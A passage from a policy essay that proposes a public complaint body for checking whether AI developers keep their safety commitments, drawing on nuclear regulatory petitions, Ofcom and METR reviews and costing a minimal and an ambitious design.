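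A voluntary body could only ask the developer to delay the release. Publishing that request would put some pressure on the developer. A government that wanted more pressure than that could let the body refer urgent cases to a regulator that can block a release, such as the European Commission.

Interim measures would help only in some cases, because developers keep their release schedules secret and most complainants would learn of a model on the day it came out. A pause would be most useful when a company had already offered a model through its own service and then announced that it would publish the weights. In the OpenAI case, the company was already using the model internally, so closer monitoring would have been a sensible interim measure.

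### What the public should learn

The NRC says it publishes a notice when it receives a petition and another when it decides one. Early publication lets other people contribute evidence and makes it harder for the agency to bury a complaint, but it also spreads unchecked allegations. After consulting companies and campaigners, Ofcom decided that it would usually publish information about a super-complaint only after assessing the complainant's eligibility. Waiting seems a reasonable compromise if the assessment takes no more than 30 days.

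Deciding who controls the redactions in a finding is harder. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review entirely, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. In METR's later work, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement about redactions.

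Every finding on a complaint should contain a statement like this. The reviewer, not the developer, should have the final say on redactions, after hearing the developer's reasons. Otherwise, a company could accept an investigation and then redact the evidence that made the finding convincing. Developers would be less willing to give a voluntary body this right, because a reviewer's mistake could expose a trade secret.

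### Remedy and follow-up

The nuclear petitions suggest that an open process and a powerful regulator are not enough. Anyone can ask the NRC to suspend a plant's licence, and the NRC has the power to do so, but none of the 38 petitions filed between 2013 and 2016 led to an order.

Older figures look better but are hard to interpret. According to the NRC Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* of 2012, the board asked NRC staff to list every time since January 1975 that the agency had granted the substantive relief a petitioner sought. The staff listed 142 decisions, or about four a year. But some of these decisions were denials, so fewer petitioners got what they asked for, and the board told the staff to amend the list.

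A petition can have some effect even if the NRC doesn't issue an order. The NRC's *Desktop Guide* (2021) allows the agency to grant part of a request or deal with the concern in another way. The NRC also inspects plants itself, so it may have dealt with the worst problems before anyone petitioned.

The NRC's petition process still had faults. NRC staff told the Inspector General that the criteria for rejecting petitions were subjective. The agency missed some of its own deadlines, and auditors found no evidence that it had done the periodic assessments it promised in 2003. A petitioner who loses cannot ask the agency's commissioners to review the decision. An AI complaint body could avoid some of these faults by publishing its results each year, including changes that companies made without an order, and by letting a different reviewer reconsider a rejected complaint.

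Reviewers can sometimes get a correction without any formal power. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. After seeing non-public material, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version. But rewriting an argument is easy for a company, and persuading one to withhold a profitable model would be much harder.

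The developer could have 30 days after a finding to publish a plan or explain why it refuses to act. The reviewer would then publish an opinion on whether the plan fixes the problem, which the Inspection Panel cannot do. The reviewer could check most promises six months later, but should check a promise about testing before the next major release. If the developer still did nothing, a regulator with the power to do so could take over the case.

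### What complaints add to audits and whistleblowers

Auditors and employees can see far more than the public can. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of automated filter. The gap made the company revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A member of the public would have had little chance of spotting the gap, but an auditor who tested the filters might have found it quickly.

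An auditor usually works through a list of questions chosen in advance, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A complaint can point the auditor to a problem that the list omitted or that arose after the last audit. The Midas Project knew no more about GPT-5.3-Codex than OpenAI's employees did, but it noticed that two public documents seemed to contradict each other and asked for an explanation.

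Complaints can also make it easier for insiders to speak up, because they give a reviewer a reason to ask questions, and answering a question is less risky than volunteering an accusation. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or doubt that anything will change, but that some tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. Public complaints can also exist alongside a channel for insiders. The NRC accepts public petitions and also has an allegation process that offers people some anonymity.

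A more difficult objection is that complaints draw attention to visible harms. If the body's staff worked through complaints in the order they arrived, a thousand complaints about a chatbot's tone could delay one about biological weapons. The body should rank cases by the severity of the possible harm and reserve some of its time for inquiries it starts itself.

Ranking complaints would reduce the distortion but not remove it, because ranking cannot help with breaches that nobody reports. A complaint body is therefore a poor substitute for regular audits, and a government that can afford only one should choose audits.

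### A minimal design

The cheapest design would have the reviewers that developers already commission handle complaints too. Anthropic, for example, could amend the contract for its yearly third-party review to let anyone submit a complaint that cites a specific commitment and public evidence of a breach. The reviewer would have 30 days to accept or reject the complaint and another 90 to publish a finding.

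The reviewer would apply the framework in force at the time, read internal documents and interview staff, but would not see model weights or have any power over releases. The developer would have to respond in public. If OpenAI had accepted such a scheme, the Midas Project's complaint of 10 February 2026 would have received an answer by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Some NRC staff said they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. If an AI complaint took twice that, because several people would work on it, ten complaints a year would take 3,000 hours, or slightly less than two full-time jobs. At an assumed $300,000 a year per specialist, the scheme would cost around $500,000 a year. The developer's staff would also have to spend time answering questions.

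This design would not cover any company that refused to join, and a company that did join could pick a lenient reviewer or end the contract after an embarrassing finding. If a company's framework was vague, the reviewer could only point that out. The process would also be too slow to stop a dangerous release. It would mainly help settle disputes about what a company had promised and whether its explanation was credible.

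### An ambitious design

A law could instead create a permanent body with its own investigators, funded by a levy on large developers. Anyone could complain, and employees and contractors could report in confidence. The body would judge developers against both their own frameworks and a legal minimum. It could require developers to hand over records, pause an irreversible release for up to 14 days, and decide what to publish. If a developer ignored a finding, the body would refer the case to a regulator that could issue orders and fines.

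Suppose the complaint body received 100 complaints a year and fully investigated ten, with four people working on each for six months. That would take 20 full-time investigators. Another six people could screen complaints and handle legal work and security. At the same assumed $300,000 per person, these 26 staff would cost about $7.8 million a year. If five developers shared this equally, each would pay just under $1.6 million, or about 0.3% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin.

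The levy would probably be the smallest drawback of such a body. Engineers would have to explain their work to investigators, and some safe models would come out late. The body would also hold sensitive evidence from several competing developers, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

Even this body would miss a skipped test that left no public trace, unless an insider reported it or one of the body's own inquiries found it. It would have little power over developers abroad, and its government could underfund it or appoint friendly reviewers. It could also end up like the nuclear petition process, which went four years without producing an order even though people had a clear right to complain and the regulator was strong enough to act.
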